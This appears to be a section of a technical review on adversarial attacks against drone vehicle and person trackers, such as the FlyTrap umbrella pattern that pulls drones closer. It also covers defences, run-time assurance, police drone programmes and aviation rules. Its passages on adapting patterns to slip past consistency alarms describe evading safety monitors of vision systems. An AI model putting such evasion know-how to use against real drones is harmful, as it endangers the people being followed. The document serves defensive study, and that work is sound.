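Wind, glare and dust cause random detection errors in flight tests, but an attacker can display a pattern that causes a particular error whenever it is in the camera's view. This is a severe test for control rules based on confidence, because calibration describes only how often the detector is right on typical images. Even if boxes with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, an attacker needs only one image from the other 5%.

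Researchers have tested patterns that hide a vehicle by lowering its detection score and patterns that shrink its bounding box while leaving the score high. The first kind may make the drone lose its target, but the low score also triggers the command gate and its fallback. With the second kind, a gate that reacts only to low confidence stays open. The wrong boxes also agree from frame to frame, so they keep the filter's covariance small and pass a stability check.

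### A shrinking box at a constant distance

A deceptive pattern can draw a drone too close to a car, as the hedge in the earlier example did by hiding part of the car. Suppose a drone is at its set distance of 20 metres from a parked car, and the pattern makes the tracker draw a box half as wide and half as high as the car. The software now estimates the distance as 40 metres, and the drone flies forward until it is 10 metres from the car.

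If the box covers a constant fraction k of the target's width, the drone stops at k times the set distance. If k shrinks as the drone approaches, the estimated distance remains too large and the drone keeps moving closer.

### FlyTrap's tests on three consumer drones

Xie and colleagues produced this effect with drones that followed people, not vehicles. The person being followed opened an umbrella with a printed pattern, and the tracker drew a small box on the umbrella instead of a full-size box around the person. The researchers call this a distance-pulling attack. They flew each of three commercial drones ten times, without access to the drones' tracking software.

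| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Started inside | Started inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Started inside | Started inside | 8 of 10 |

A person can catch the drone with a net at 9 metres, and a distance of 0.5 metres counts as a crash. The researchers estimated the distances using the drone's height and an observer who walked beside it past ground markers. The sample of ten flights is also small, so a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%.

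A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten repeated tests, so the printed pattern, rather than the umbrella covering the person, probably misled the trackers. But only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the Mini 4 Pro checks the state of its track and that the Neo and the HoverAir do not. They cannot confirm this from their flights, because the Mini 4 Pro also started about six times as far away as the other two.

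The Mini 4 Pro's remote controller showed that the box had shrunk to a small part of the umbrella. An operator could have seen the error but would have had little time to react. In that recording, the drone was flying forward at 5 m/s and descending at 2.5 m/s, fast enough to cover 12 metres in about two seconds.

The paper also reports success rates of 100% from trials in which an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella, instead of flying it, until the box returned to its original size. These trials leave out the effects of flight speed and delay, and the researchers had full knowledge of the trackers. The seven starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials began inside the 9-metre limit. The 0.5-metre limit is more informative. Two of the six combinations of tracker and pattern reached it every time, and the other four never did.

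UC Irvine (2026) announced that the team had reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir. In the announcement, Xie called for rethinking the use of such drones in public places and law enforcement. According to Military.com's *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), DJI confirmed that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, because it does not make drones for military purposes. DJI did not mention a fix in its reply, and the article included no reply from HoverAir.

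### Printed patterns on cars

Most tests with vehicles have tried to hide them from the detector, and the results conflict. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes an early test with printed patterns on and around real cars. Woo and Lee (2026) reproduce measurements from it in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. From a height of about 40 metres, patterns on car roofs cut the detector's average score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value. From a drone at about 60 metres, the figure ranged from 21% to 75%, depending on the car and the light. At that height, a normal score of 0.90 would fall to between 0.19 and 0.67, so a drone with a threshold of 0.5 would sometimes keep its target.

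A year later, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reported that printed patterns failed completely against another type of detector. It concluded that ordinary camouflage was easier to use.

Woo and Lee's new results come from patterns inserted into images by software. Without a pattern, the detector's average precision was 56.2%. A pattern designed to deceive it lowered this to 6.0%, but a control pattern on the same part of the car lowered it to 20.0%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the deceptive design. However, the control alone accounts for about 70% of the loss in average precision, compared with about 40% of the reduction in score.

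*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) found the same problem in simulation. Its patterns made four detectors miss 2.9% to 6.8% of previously detected vehicles, but half to nine-tenths of this effect also appeared with a control of the same size. Many published success rates may therefore partly measure the effect of covering the roof with anything.

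Camera height strongly affected how well the pattern worked against a different kind of model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Seen from almost directly above, the pattern succeeded against 69% of vehicles at 19 to 30 metres but only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. From higher up, the pattern covers fewer pixels, so the camera loses its fine detail.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed patterns for two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that corresponded to real flying heights. The patterns did not succeed in any of the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range of heights. The team calculated an upper limit of 13.3% on the success rate, which does not rule out the 12.1% from their simulation. That calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they came from only seven poses. If each pose counts once, the limit rises to about 35%.

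*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) also used model vehicles, which were 3D-printed, 18 centimetres long, and had images projected onto them. It produced too few photographs to calculate a reliable average precision. None of these vehicle studies tested whether a pattern could shrink a car's bounding box and draw a following drone closer.

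### Training against patterns and detecting them

One defence is to train the detector on altered images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, blacked out the background around cars and placed random patches on the cars so that the detector would learn to rely on the cars' own features. They then added ordinary images to reduce false detections. The table shows the average score the detector gave to real cars.

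| Images | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street camera, no pattern | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street camera, attacker does not know the defence | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street camera, attacker knows the defence | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Moving drone, no pattern | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Moving drone, attacker knows the defence | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Motion blur, no pattern | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed pattern | 0.23 | 0.59 |

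ARMOR kept the average score above the usual threshold of 0.5 in every row. In the third row, however, the standard deviation was 0.20, so about 27% of cars would still score below 0.5 if the scores followed a bell curve. Wang and colleagues also tried five other versions of the attack, and the strongest lowered the average to 0.48. The printed patterns were an easier test because they came from an attacker who did not know the defence.

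ARMOR's drawback is its weaker performance under motion blur. On blurred images without a deceptive pattern, its average score fell to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary training. A manoeuvring drone often records blurred images and will encounter far more of them than deceptive patterns.

Defences that process the image before detection did worse. Against the attacker who did not know the defence, software that locates and masks suspicious patches reached an average of 0.48, and image compression reached 0.42. In one example, the software found and masked only one of two patches, and the detector still missed the car under that patch.

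Other software raises an alarm when it finds an unfamiliar or unexplained region. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, which sends an alert if part of an image seems to contain an object but the detector has drawn no box there. A proof guarantees that DetectorGuard protects objects that meet certain conditions against any hiding pattern within stated limits, even if the attacker knows the defence. The proof concerns hidden objects, but in a distance-pulling attack the tracker still draws a box on the target, and the box is the wrong size.

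### Consistency checks against an attacker who knows them

A wrong box may have a high score and still behave oddly over time. Xie and colleagues tested three published alarms based on this idea. PercepGuard checks whether the shape and movement of the last ten boxes fit a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with one from a second detector and checks whether the person's posture changes naturally. The table shows how often each alarm went off on recorded video, averaged over four trackers.

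| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary following | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Deceptive pattern | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern adapted to the alarm | 2.8% | 52.4% |

Adapting the pattern made PercepGuard almost useless. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but it did so more often for an ordinary umbrella than for the attack. A drone that stopped following at every alarm would therefore stop often in rainy weather. On recordings, adapting the pattern lowered the attack's success rate by at most about 10 percentage points for any tracker, and raised it for one.

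The third alarm, VisionGuard, monitors the drone's own motion for sudden changes. In simulation it stayed silent during the attack at every threshold, including those at which it went off in ordinary flight. Distance-pulling can be gradual, so the drone's motion resembles that of a drone following someone walking away. The evidence is limited because the test compared one attacked flight with one ordinary flight, each lasting about 13 seconds and moving along a single line.

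### Distance measured without the box

A more direct check compares the box with how far the drone has flown. If a parked car is 40 metres away and the drone moves 5 metres closer, the box should become 14% wider. If the car is really 20 metres away and the box covers a fixed part of it, the box becomes 33% wider, which exposes the error. The check is weaker for a moving car, because the car's speed also affects how fast the box grows. It can also fail if the box covers a shrinking part of the car. If that part narrows by 14% during the approach, the box grows by the amount expected for a car at 40 metres.

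The drone can also estimate the car's distance from the position of the box in the image. From a height of 10 metres, a car on level ground 20 metres away appears 30 degrees below the horizon, while one 40 metres away appears about 14 degrees below it. A pattern that shrinks the box without moving it off the car does not change this angle much. But the estimate depends on the height of the ground. If the road lies 5 metres below the level the drone assumes, a car 30 metres away appears to be 20 metres away. Xie and colleagues did not test these geometric checks.

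A laser, radar or stereo sensor can measure the distance without using the size of the box. DroneXL (2026) points out that the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors against which to check its tracking camera, and suggests combining the camera with other sensors. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors, which the article also proposes, support the geometric checks, but they measure only the drone's own position and movement, not the distance to the target.

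Independent distance measurements can also be attacked. The 6-metre limit in the FlyTrap flights comes from an earlier attack that used projected light to disturb the distance measurements of stereo cameras. A drone that relies on a stereo camera therefore needs to stop an unwanted approach before it comes within that distance. Stereo measurements also become unreliable at long range, as they did in the *NOVA* flights.

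The safest use of a range sensor is to enforce a minimum separation regardless of the detector's output, which is a simple form of run-time assurance. The control barrier function described earlier does not provide this protection if its distance estimate comes from the bounding box. With a 20-metre limit and a 4-metre error bound, an estimate of 40 metres permits the drone to approach at up to 8 m/s, even though the car in the example is already only 20 metres away. The safety proof does not apply because the true error of 20 metres exceeds the 4-metre bound.

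With an exact range reading of 20 metres, the same rule permits no approach. The software can use the shorter distance without deciding which measurement is correct. It can also use the distance to the nearest object in the drone's path without recognising the car, although a branch or lamp post may then stop the drone unnecessarily and make it lose the car. Xie and colleagues tested neither an independent range sensor nor an enforced minimum separation, so the case for both rests on geometry, not on flights against an attacker who knows about them.

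## Deployed drones, accident reports and safety rules

The drones in the umbrella tests were consumer models, but police in the United States also use drones that can follow cars automatically. Police fly these in "drone as first responder" (DFR) programmes, in which a drone goes to an emergency call and sends back live video before officers arrive. According to CJTTEC, a US centre that evaluates police technology, a remote pilot launches the drone in some programmes and a sensor triggers the launch in others. TechSpot reported that by February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waivers needed to automate drone flights. That figure includes agencies whether or not their drones follow vehicles.

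### Following a car with one click

Flock Safety, known for roadside cameras that read licence plates, sells one such system. The operator starts its Vehicle Follow feature with a single click, and the drone then trails the chosen vehicle, matching its speed and direction. If the vehicle goes behind a building or trees, the software predicts its path. Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025) presents the feature as a way to avoid dangerous car chases, because officers can stay back until they are in position. The announcement gives no figures for how often the drone loses a vehicle or picks up the wrong one, and it does not describe what the drone does if a hidden vehicle fails to reappear.

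Several local governments have adopted Flock's drones. GovTech's *Drone Program Gives Fort Worth Police ‘Eyes in the Sky’* (2026) describes a free one-year deployment in Texas with two drones and a team of ten. *Being Followed By A Drone While Driving* (Clark, 2026) reports a one-year pilot in Denver, where some officials complained that nobody had fully informed them of the agreement. It also describes an approved programme in Oakland County, Michigan, that went ahead despite public concern about surveillance.

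Flock also lets one pilot control up to four drones, if the agency has the required FAA waiver. The drones that the pilot is not flying hover or follow automated paths. If a pilot watches four drones in turn for 15 seconds each, an identity switch on a drone that is following a car could go unnoticed for 45 seconds. In that time the original car, at 15 m/s, would travel 675 metres.

### When the vehicle disappears

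The X10, a drone made by the US company Skydio, has a following feature called Shadow, which is still in beta (Skydio, 2026). The pilot selects a person or vehicle by clicking on the box around it. If the vehicle goes out of sight, the software predicts its motion by assuming a roughly constant velocity, and tries for about five seconds to find it again. Skydio warns in the operator manual that Shadow "may mistakenly jump tracks" to a similar subject during this time.

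Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s goes behind a building and brakes at 3 m/s². After five seconds it has stopped 37.5 metres further on, but the software's predicted position is 75 metres on. A similar car that overtook it and kept going at 15 m/s would emerge close to the predicted position. The wrong car would then match the prediction better, and its colour and position would not lower the detector's confidence.

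DJI, which makes two of the drones in the umbrella tests, gives users more chances to step in. According to its developer documentation for ActiveTrack, which covers older models, the drone hovers with its camera pointed at the target and starts to follow only after the user confirms the box around it. During the flight, the software reports whether tracking confidence is high or low. DJI says low confidence means the drone may soon ask for confirmation or lose the target. If confidence drops too far, the drone stops following and either reports the target lost or asks the user to confirm it again.

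Prompting the user is a sensible response when the tracker is uncertain, although a car at 15 m/s gets 150 metres away if the user takes ten seconds to answer. The user also gets no prompt if the tracker follows a look-alike with high confidence.

Parrot's *How does the Vehicle mission work with ANAFI Ai?* describes a mode in which the drone follows the vehicle that the pilot is travelling in. Parrot warns that the drone will not hover if the pilot stops giving commands. Letting go of the sticks, which stops most camera drones, would leave this one following the vehicle.

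### Limits that do not depend on the bounding box

Shadow keeps the viewing distance at which the pilot started it, rather than a fixed stand-off distance, and any manual adjustment sets a new one. Its limits on height and viewing angle matter more for safety. The drone follows only when it is at least 60 feet (18 metres) above the ground, and it does not move closer once it is looking down at the subject at about 75 degrees. At the minimum height, that angle puts the drone about 5 metres from the subject horizontally.

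Even if a shrinking bounding box made the drone fly forward until it was above the car, the height limit would keep it about 18 metres above the road. The limit works even when the drone is following the wrong vehicle, because it does not depend on the bounding box or the vehicle's identity. It does require an accurate measurement of height above the ground, and it does not protect against collisions with buildings or wires.

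For those, Skydio relies on obstacle avoidance. If the drone detects a possible obstacle, it may stop following and hold its position while the camera keeps tracking. Shadow will not follow with obstacle avoidance off, and Skydio tells pilots to switch it off in rain, so only the camera tracks then. At night, obstacle avoidance requires NightSense, a set of lights for the navigation cameras, and the drone's top speed falls to 18 mph (8 m/s). The normal limit for following is 45 mph (20 m/s), according to Skydio's release notes for a related model.

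When a vehicle approaches, a drone running DJI's older system by default tilts its camera down as the vehicle passes underneath, rather than backing away. If the camera reaches the limit of its tilt range, the drone loses the target and the mission stops. A drone that keeps its distance from a car ahead may therefore not maintain that distance if the car turns round and drives toward it.

### Who confirms the vehicle

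In all these systems, a person chooses or confirms the target at the start. When a roadside camera detects a stolen car, Flock Safety has the drone operator compare the vehicle with the camera's image. Under Gainesville Police Department policy in Florida, the remote pilot alone decides whether to fly a mission, and nobody of any rank may overrule a decision not to fly. Agencies are largely responsible for training. In its contract with the City of Everett in Washington, Flock offers no warranty that its training is effective and leaves the city responsible for its crew.

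Confirming the target vehicle at the start does not rule out an identity switch ten minutes later. An earlier example assumed a 2% chance of a switch per passing car. At that rate, the chance of being on the wrong vehicle reaches 33% after 20 cars. If the operator rereads the licence plate after every fifth car, the chance stays below 10%, provided the reading is correct and the operator returns to the right car after a mismatch.

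Flock's drones already have the equipment to check that they are still following the right car. When the operator zooms in on a plate, the software checks it against lists of wanted vehicles. After every gap in tracking, the same software could check that the car in view still has the plate of the car the operator chose. The check would fail if the plate were dirty or the angle poor, but the operator would see the failure and could respond.

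### What the records can establish

Flock Safety states that every flight in Fort Worth is logged automatically, and Gainesville's policy requires a log after each flight. According to its manual (DJI, 2025), the Matrice 4, a professional drone, automatically stores flight data in its internal memory. Its photographs can also include the distance to a point, measured by laser rangefinder. Skydio offers agencies a template policy that includes a public web page on how and why they use drones.

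An investigator can see from a flight path and a video that the drone left one white van and followed another. To find out why, the investigator would need the boxes, the detection scores, the track's identity number and its predicted position for each frame, along with the times when the operator confirmed the target. An agency could also use these records to calibrate identity confidence.

### Privacy and wrongful pursuit

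Critics object to these drones even when they follow the right car. EFF, a US digital-rights organisation, describes them as flying licence-plate readers that make it easier for police to follow people. Citing an analysis of the programme in Chula Vista, California, it also points out that many flights answer low-risk calls, such as those about loud music. Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* reports that the drones record along their whole route, so they may film private gardens on the way to the scene.

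Experience with Flock's roadside cameras gives these worries some weight. McNabb (2026), in *Powerful Public Safety Technology Needs Powerful Guardrails*, cites a Washington Post count of at least 50 officers accused, charged or convicted of misusing plate readers. Some allegedly searched for former partners. Police searched data from ten cameras in Utah more than five million times in about four years, and most of the searches came from other states. The City of Berkeley (2026) recorded that police in Mountain View, California, discovered that Flock had switched on a nationwide setting that gave federal agencies access to their data.

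Flock replies that its cameras do a great deal of good and that a small number of officers misuse them. It says the cameras helped in cases involving 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen vehicles in July 2026. By January 2027 it will require police customers to use software that looks for unusual searches, and to link each search to a criminal case. It will also cut the standard storage period from 30 days to seven. Critics answer that legislatures, not a vendor, should set such limits.

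These measures address deliberate misuse. They would not catch a drone that accidentally switches from a stolen car to a similar one, because the flight would still have a valid case number. Misidentifying a vehicle can have serious consequences. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four girls at gunpoint after a plate reader matched their car to a stolen vehicle, which was a motorcycle from another state with the same plate number. No drone was involved, but the case shows that a plate can be read correctly and still be matched to the wrong vehicle, and that officers may act on the match.

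Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, offers a counter-argument in a TechSpot report. He describes a call in which police sent a drone instead of an officer with flashing lights, and says this avoided a dangerous encounter. Drones may well prevent some wrongful stops by giving officers a better view before they arrive, but Langley's example is a single incident. Testing the claim would require counts of wrongful stops with and without drones.

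### Why accident reports can miss following errors

Accident reports are a poor source of evidence about such mistakes. Under Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones, a pilot must report an accident within ten days if it causes serious injury, loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The pilot would not have to report a drone that followed the wrong car for ten minutes and flew home, or one that came within 2 metres of a windscreen without hitting it.

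A crash that meets the reporting criteria may still be hard to recognise as a following error. If a drone hits a lamp post while following a vehicle it has mistaken for its target, the report can truthfully list the cause as a collision with an obstacle. To count high-confidence detection errors, regulators would need a separate system for reporting near misses and lost or mistaken targets, and each report would have to include the flight mode.

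### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software computed in the final seconds before the crash, a kind of detail that an ordinary drone report would lack.

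| Time before impact | Classification | Software's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Changes between "vehicle" and "other" | Predicts that the object is stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Predicts that it is stationary |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Recognises a collision course but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Starts to slow down and sounds an alert |

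The sensors detected Herzberg in time. But whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that her steady walk would take her into the car's lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. At about 19 m/s, the car travelled about 19 metres during the delay. The car's human operator, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone. The Board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators.

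A drone's tracker that matches boxes only within a class will start a new track, with no known speed, if the detector relabels a car as a "van" in one frame. With 30 detections a second, it soon measures the speed again. But if the class changes just before the car goes behind a building, the tracker may predict that a car moving at 15 m/s is standing still, which would put its predicted position 15 metres behind the car after one second. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the motion history when the class changes.

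A command gate that waits for several consistent frames causes a similar delay. Waiting filters out brief false detections, but during an approach the drone gets closer while it waits. A police pilot who is managing several drones and answering a radio could also have a lapse like the operator's.

Uber's car could avoid the collision only by braking or swerving, while a drone can also climb, and at 18 metres up it can pass over the vehicle it misjudged. The car made its prediction errors even though it had radar and laser scanners to measure distance. A drone with a single camera could make the same errors and also get the distance wrong.

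Volvo had built the car with a simpler system, automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Run-time assurance step by step

Run-time assurance gives such a simple system a permanent place in the design. The standards body ASTM sets out the method for aircraft in F3269, most fully in its 2021 edition. The idea is that engineers may be unable to prove that a neural network always works, but they can surround it with parts that are simple enough to verify. On a drone that follows a car, it would work like this:

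1. The complex function, here the detector, tracker and following controller, proposes a command.
2. A trusted monitor checks the drone's state with its own inputs, such as a range sensor and a height sensor.
3. If the state is within its limits, the command goes to the flight controller.
4. If a limit is about to fail, a switch blocks the command and starts a recovery action.
5. The drone returns to following only after the state has been well inside the limits for some time.

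The switching condition has to leave room to stop. For a stationary car, the monitor can use:

switching distance = minimum distance + v × delay + v² / (2 × braking)

Here v is the drone's approach speed. Suppose the drone must stay 10 metres from the car, needs 0.5 seconds to react and can brake at 4 m/s². At 5 m/s, the speed of the deceived drone in the umbrella recording, the monitor has to take over at 10 + 2.5 + 3.1 = 15.6 metres. If it took over at 10 metres, the drone would stop about 4 metres from the car.

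A drone needs a larger margin when following a moving car, because the car may brake harder than the drone. If both are travelling at 15 m/s and the car brakes at 6 m/s², the drone closes the gap by about 17 metres before it stops. The switching distance is then 27 metres, so a drone at the car's height could not safely follow 20 metres behind it. Flying well above the car avoids the problem, which is a good reason for a height limit like Skydio's.

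The main attraction of run-time assurance is that the monitor works whether or not detection scores are well calibrated. This independence is also its limit, because a range sensor can measure that the drone is 20 metres behind a van but not whether it is the right van. A designer could add a monitor for identity, such as the repeated plate check, or a time limit after which the drone stops following until the operator confirms the vehicle again. A geofence, a boundary that the drone may not cross, limits how far the drone can follow the wrong vehicle. Skydio's drones stop 1 to 2 metres short of such a boundary.

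### Hovering, climbing, returning and landing

The design also depends on the recovery action being safe, and none of the usual four is safe in every situation.

| Action | Useful when | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | The vehicle is briefly out of sight | A helicopter is approaching at the same height |
| Climb | The drone is too close to a car | A bridge or a crewed aircraft is overhead |
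| Return | The radio link has failed | The battery cannot cover the distance against the wind |
| Land | Navigation has failed or the battery is nearly empty | The drone is above a busy road |

DJI's older system hovers when it needs confirmation, which gives the operator time to think, but hovering is the wrong response to air traffic. Skydio instructs pilots to give way to all crewed aircraft by descending below 200 feet (60 metres), moving to within 50 feet of a building, or both. Climbing is the quickest way to get clear of a car, but it could be the most dangerous choice if a police helicopter joins the pursuit. The X10 receives position signals from nearby aircraft, but Skydio cautions that a few aircraft do not transmit them.

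A drone that loses its radio link usually returns. In a procedure for its drones, Skydio (2024) states that an aircraft carrying out an automatic "skill" when the link is lost continues until a timer runs out, and only then returns. If following counts as a skill and the timer is set to 20 seconds, a drone behind a car at 15 m/s would travel another 300 metres without an operator able to correct it. The return can also fail. In *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?*, Mark mentions a US Army drone that did not come back after losing its link.

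An emergency landing can be dangerous because the drone comes down wherever it happens to be. According to Skydio, an X10 that loses both satellite positioning and visual navigation holds its height by air pressure and, by default, begins an emergency landing after five seconds without pilot input. This is reasonable over a field, but a drone that follows cars is likely to be over a motorway, where it could land in front of traffic.

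Skydio's dock system deals with part of this problem by giving a returning drone fallback landing sites. The drone tries up to ten times to land in its dock, then goes to a landing point the agency chose in advance, and if that fails, picks its own spot. A recovery controller for a drone that follows vehicles could use a similar sequence, hovering if the air is clear, moving sideways off the road if it is not, and landing only once the drone is away from traffic. To choose among these actions, the controller needs the drone's position, height and battery level and a map, but no output from the vehicle detector.

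### What aviation rules require

Regulators ask for evidence of safety in several ways. Of the four texts below, only the European guidance deals directly with the confidence of a machine-learning system.

| Text | Main requirement | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper on machine learning, Issue 2 (2024) | Evidence about data, training, performance and monitoring | Asks for a measure of confidence but sets no calibration limit |
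| SORA 2.5 (2024) | Safety measures in proportion to ground and air risk | Not required |
| FAA Part 107 and waivers | Visual line of sight, unless the FAA grants an exception | Not required |
| ASTM F3269 (2021) | A trusted monitor and recovery function | Not required |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote its concept paper for systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and left more autonomous systems for later. EASA advises developers to define the conditions in which the system is meant to operate and monitor whether its inputs stay within them. It also advises them to design the system to indicate how much confidence its output deserves, based on measured performance or an estimate of uncertainty. The conformal error bounds for runway detection are one way to do this. But the guidance is not legally binding, and a developer could satisfy its wording with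 a score that is well calibrated on average but badly wrong against a background of trees. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI and opened them for comment.

SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. An operator first rates the risk to people on the ground, using the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and then the risk of meeting other aircraft. The two ratings give a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence for each safety measure. The operator also has to define the space the drone will fly in and show that it will stay inside. This suits a survey flight better than a pursuit, because the driver of the car chooses the route. A following drone needs a boundary where it will stop following the car, even when the tracker's confidence is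 high.

In the United States, Part 107 requires the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight. Flights out of their sight need an exception, and according to Skydio's July 2026 manual, operators must still carry an FAA waiver or authorisation for them. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace most individual waivers with standard permits and certificates. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted industry standards. These rules concern collisions, reliability and the people responsible for the flight, so a drone could comply with them while following the wrong vehicle.

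F3269 does not rely on calibrated confidence, because it treats the complex function as untrustworthy. That approach is sound for separation, where a simple sensor can check the result. Often no simple sensor can check a vehicle's identity, so the system needs calibrated confidence or a human check. Regulators could reasonably require one of the two for police drones, along with a record of how often it failed.

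### Military rules and misidentification

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and measures to reduce the chance of unintended attacks. It does not define the appropriate level of judgment or set a standard for detection scores. People may exercise this judgment well before a strike. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone relied on a map drawn by a person but selected the target itself.

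Human analysts can make the same mistake as a tracker. On 29 August 2021, US forces in Kabul followed a white Toyota Corolla from the air for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing a bombing. They then struck the car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver worked for an aid organisation. An Air Force review blamed execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The analysts read each of the car's stops as further evidence for what they already believed. Like the repeated detections of a signpost that made a tracker nearly certain, these observations were not independent, so adding more did not make the identification more reliable.
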